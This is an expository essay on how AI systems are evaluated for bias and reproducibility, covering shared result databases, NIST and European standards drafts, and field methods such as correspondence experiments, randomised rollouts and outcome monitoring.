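Two evaluators using different evaluation software have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, on the same test of general knowledge. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, keeps a shared database to make such differences visible. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Each record has fields for who ran the test, the software and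 settings they used and, where possible, the model's answers, but many of these fields are empty. In 98% of the results, the service that ran the model was unknown or missing.

Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 published benchmarks on three models and compared the scores question by question. On one benchmark, the original and repeat runs contained different questions, although both had followed the same procedure. On another, a model's original answers were blank and had scored zero, while the repeat run produced real answers. The average scores could not have revealed either problem. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends that evaluators routinely publish results for each question, and presents a collection of 10 million responses to show that this is feasible.

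Shared records can show that two laboratories disagree, but not which is right. To determine that, bias testing would need a reference with a known true value, like the hospital's serum. An evaluator could alter a copy of a model to reject women 5 percentage points more often than equally qualified men, then check whether a test measures that gap. The evaluator could use this reference model to calibrate tests of unequal decisions, but not tests for stereotypes or cold reference letters.

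### Official guidance in late 2026

Most official guidance is voluntary, unfinished or both. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark testing. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the draft's aim and suggested ways to expand it. The statistical guidance by Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, came out in February.

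NIST also announced a programme in July that tests models on data that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme uses the same data and scoring for every model, so it is the nearest thing to repeat measurement under common conditions. A draft framework from August, NIST AI 200-2, instead helps organisations design tests for their own purposes (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)).

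Government institutes in several countries cooperate through an international network. NIST reports that the network reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing in December 2025. A best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), followed in July 2026. It does not cover how to build a test or how to interpret the results, the two steps that most disputes about fairness concern. The UK AI Security Institute, which has worked jointly with CAISI, contributes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. The EvalEval database can convert Inspect results automatically.

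The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, in 2021. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), describes methods for assessing bias at every stage of a system's life. A technical report provides information but does not set requirements that a company could be tested against.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard with such requirements, prEN 18283, at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted such a standard, a company that follows it can presume it meets the matching part of the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, a working draft circulated in March 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft standard dated November. Its scope includes bias that the companies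 making and using a system do not want, judged by their own specifications for it. If the final text relies heavily on that test, those companies will have a large say in what counts as bias.

The process has critics too. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its formal vote if the public consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then be left for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission how it supervises the work, after the Commission said it "is not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce. *Standardised bias?* questions whether such bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights.

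### Measuring a system in use

Even a perfect standard for laboratory tests would not show how a system affects people. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes how NIST's ARIA programme adds field tests with human users to model tests and deliberate attacks. The methods for carrying uncertainty through to ARIA's final scores are still in development, according to NIST's report on the pilot. Social scientists and medical researchers already have several ways to study systems in use.

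In a **correspondence experiment**, researchers send real employers matched applications, as in the résumé experiment of 2004. If an employer screens applicants with software, the experiment tests the software, the cut-off and the recruiter together, and researchers do not need the employer's permission. To find a gap of 3 percentage points when about 10% of applicants get an interview, they need some 1,600 applications per group. They learn whether the whole process discriminates, but not which part is responsible. They also take up the time of recruiters who never agreed to take part.

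**Randomised introduction.** A city can draw lots to decide which welfare applications a new model screens and which go to caseworkers. The two groups will differ only by chance, so the city can attribute a difference in wrongful investigations to the screening method. If it assigns whole offices instead, it needs more applications, because people at the same office tend to have similar results. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of applications per office and ρ measures how similar results are within an office. With 100 applications per office and a ρ of only 0.02, the city needs about three times as many applications.

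**Monitoring outcomes.** After release, an organisation can track error rates by group and look for changes. But it often learns the truth only about the people it acted on. A welfare office that investigates only flagged applicants will find out which of them were wrongly flagged, but not which others it should have flagged. It can fill this gap by also investigating a small random sample of unflagged applicants, though this burdens some people whom nobody suspects. CAISI's March 2026 report on monitoring, NIST AI 800-4, collects practices and obstacles from workshops and published research (NIST).

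Complaints can reveal faults that no tester thought of, but they are a poor guide to how common a fault is. Suppose a bank wrongly rejects 1,000 customers in one group and 2,000 in another. If 10% of those rejected in the first group complain and 3% in the second, the bank receives 100 complaints from the first group and 60 from the group it has harmed more. Complaints can be very rare when people do not know that software has assessed them, as under New York's hiring law.

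### Whether to fix a definition now

Weidinger and colleagues' case for an evaluation science is strongest where it does not depend on a particular idea of fairness. People who disagree about whether error rates should be equal across groups can still agree that 100 cases are too few and that evaluators should check an AI judge against human ratings.

The main objection to shared standards is that adopting one too early can lock in a single definition of a disputed idea. The four-fifths rule supports this concern. American agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rough guide, and its ratio is still the core of New York's audits despite its known faults. Companies that have built products and contracts around a definition have a reason to defend it. Metrologists have redefined the metre several times, but few people had a stake in the choice, whereas a new definition of fairness can change who gets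 a job.

Weidinger and colleagues allow for this by asking evaluators to keep refining their metrics. But changing a metric means that earlier and later scores can no longer be compared, as happened when the Foundation Model Transparency Index replaced most of its questions.

Evaluators could also standardise the steps of measurement and leave the definitions open. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas, 2024) proposes that evaluators set out the concept, the context of use and the metric, and explain how they put each into practice. Two evaluators with opposed ideas of fairness could both follow such a standard and check each other's work. However, the standard would not supply a pass mark, so a regulator who needs one has to choose a definition. The regulator can make that choice easier to correct by setting a date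 on which it lapses unless renewed.
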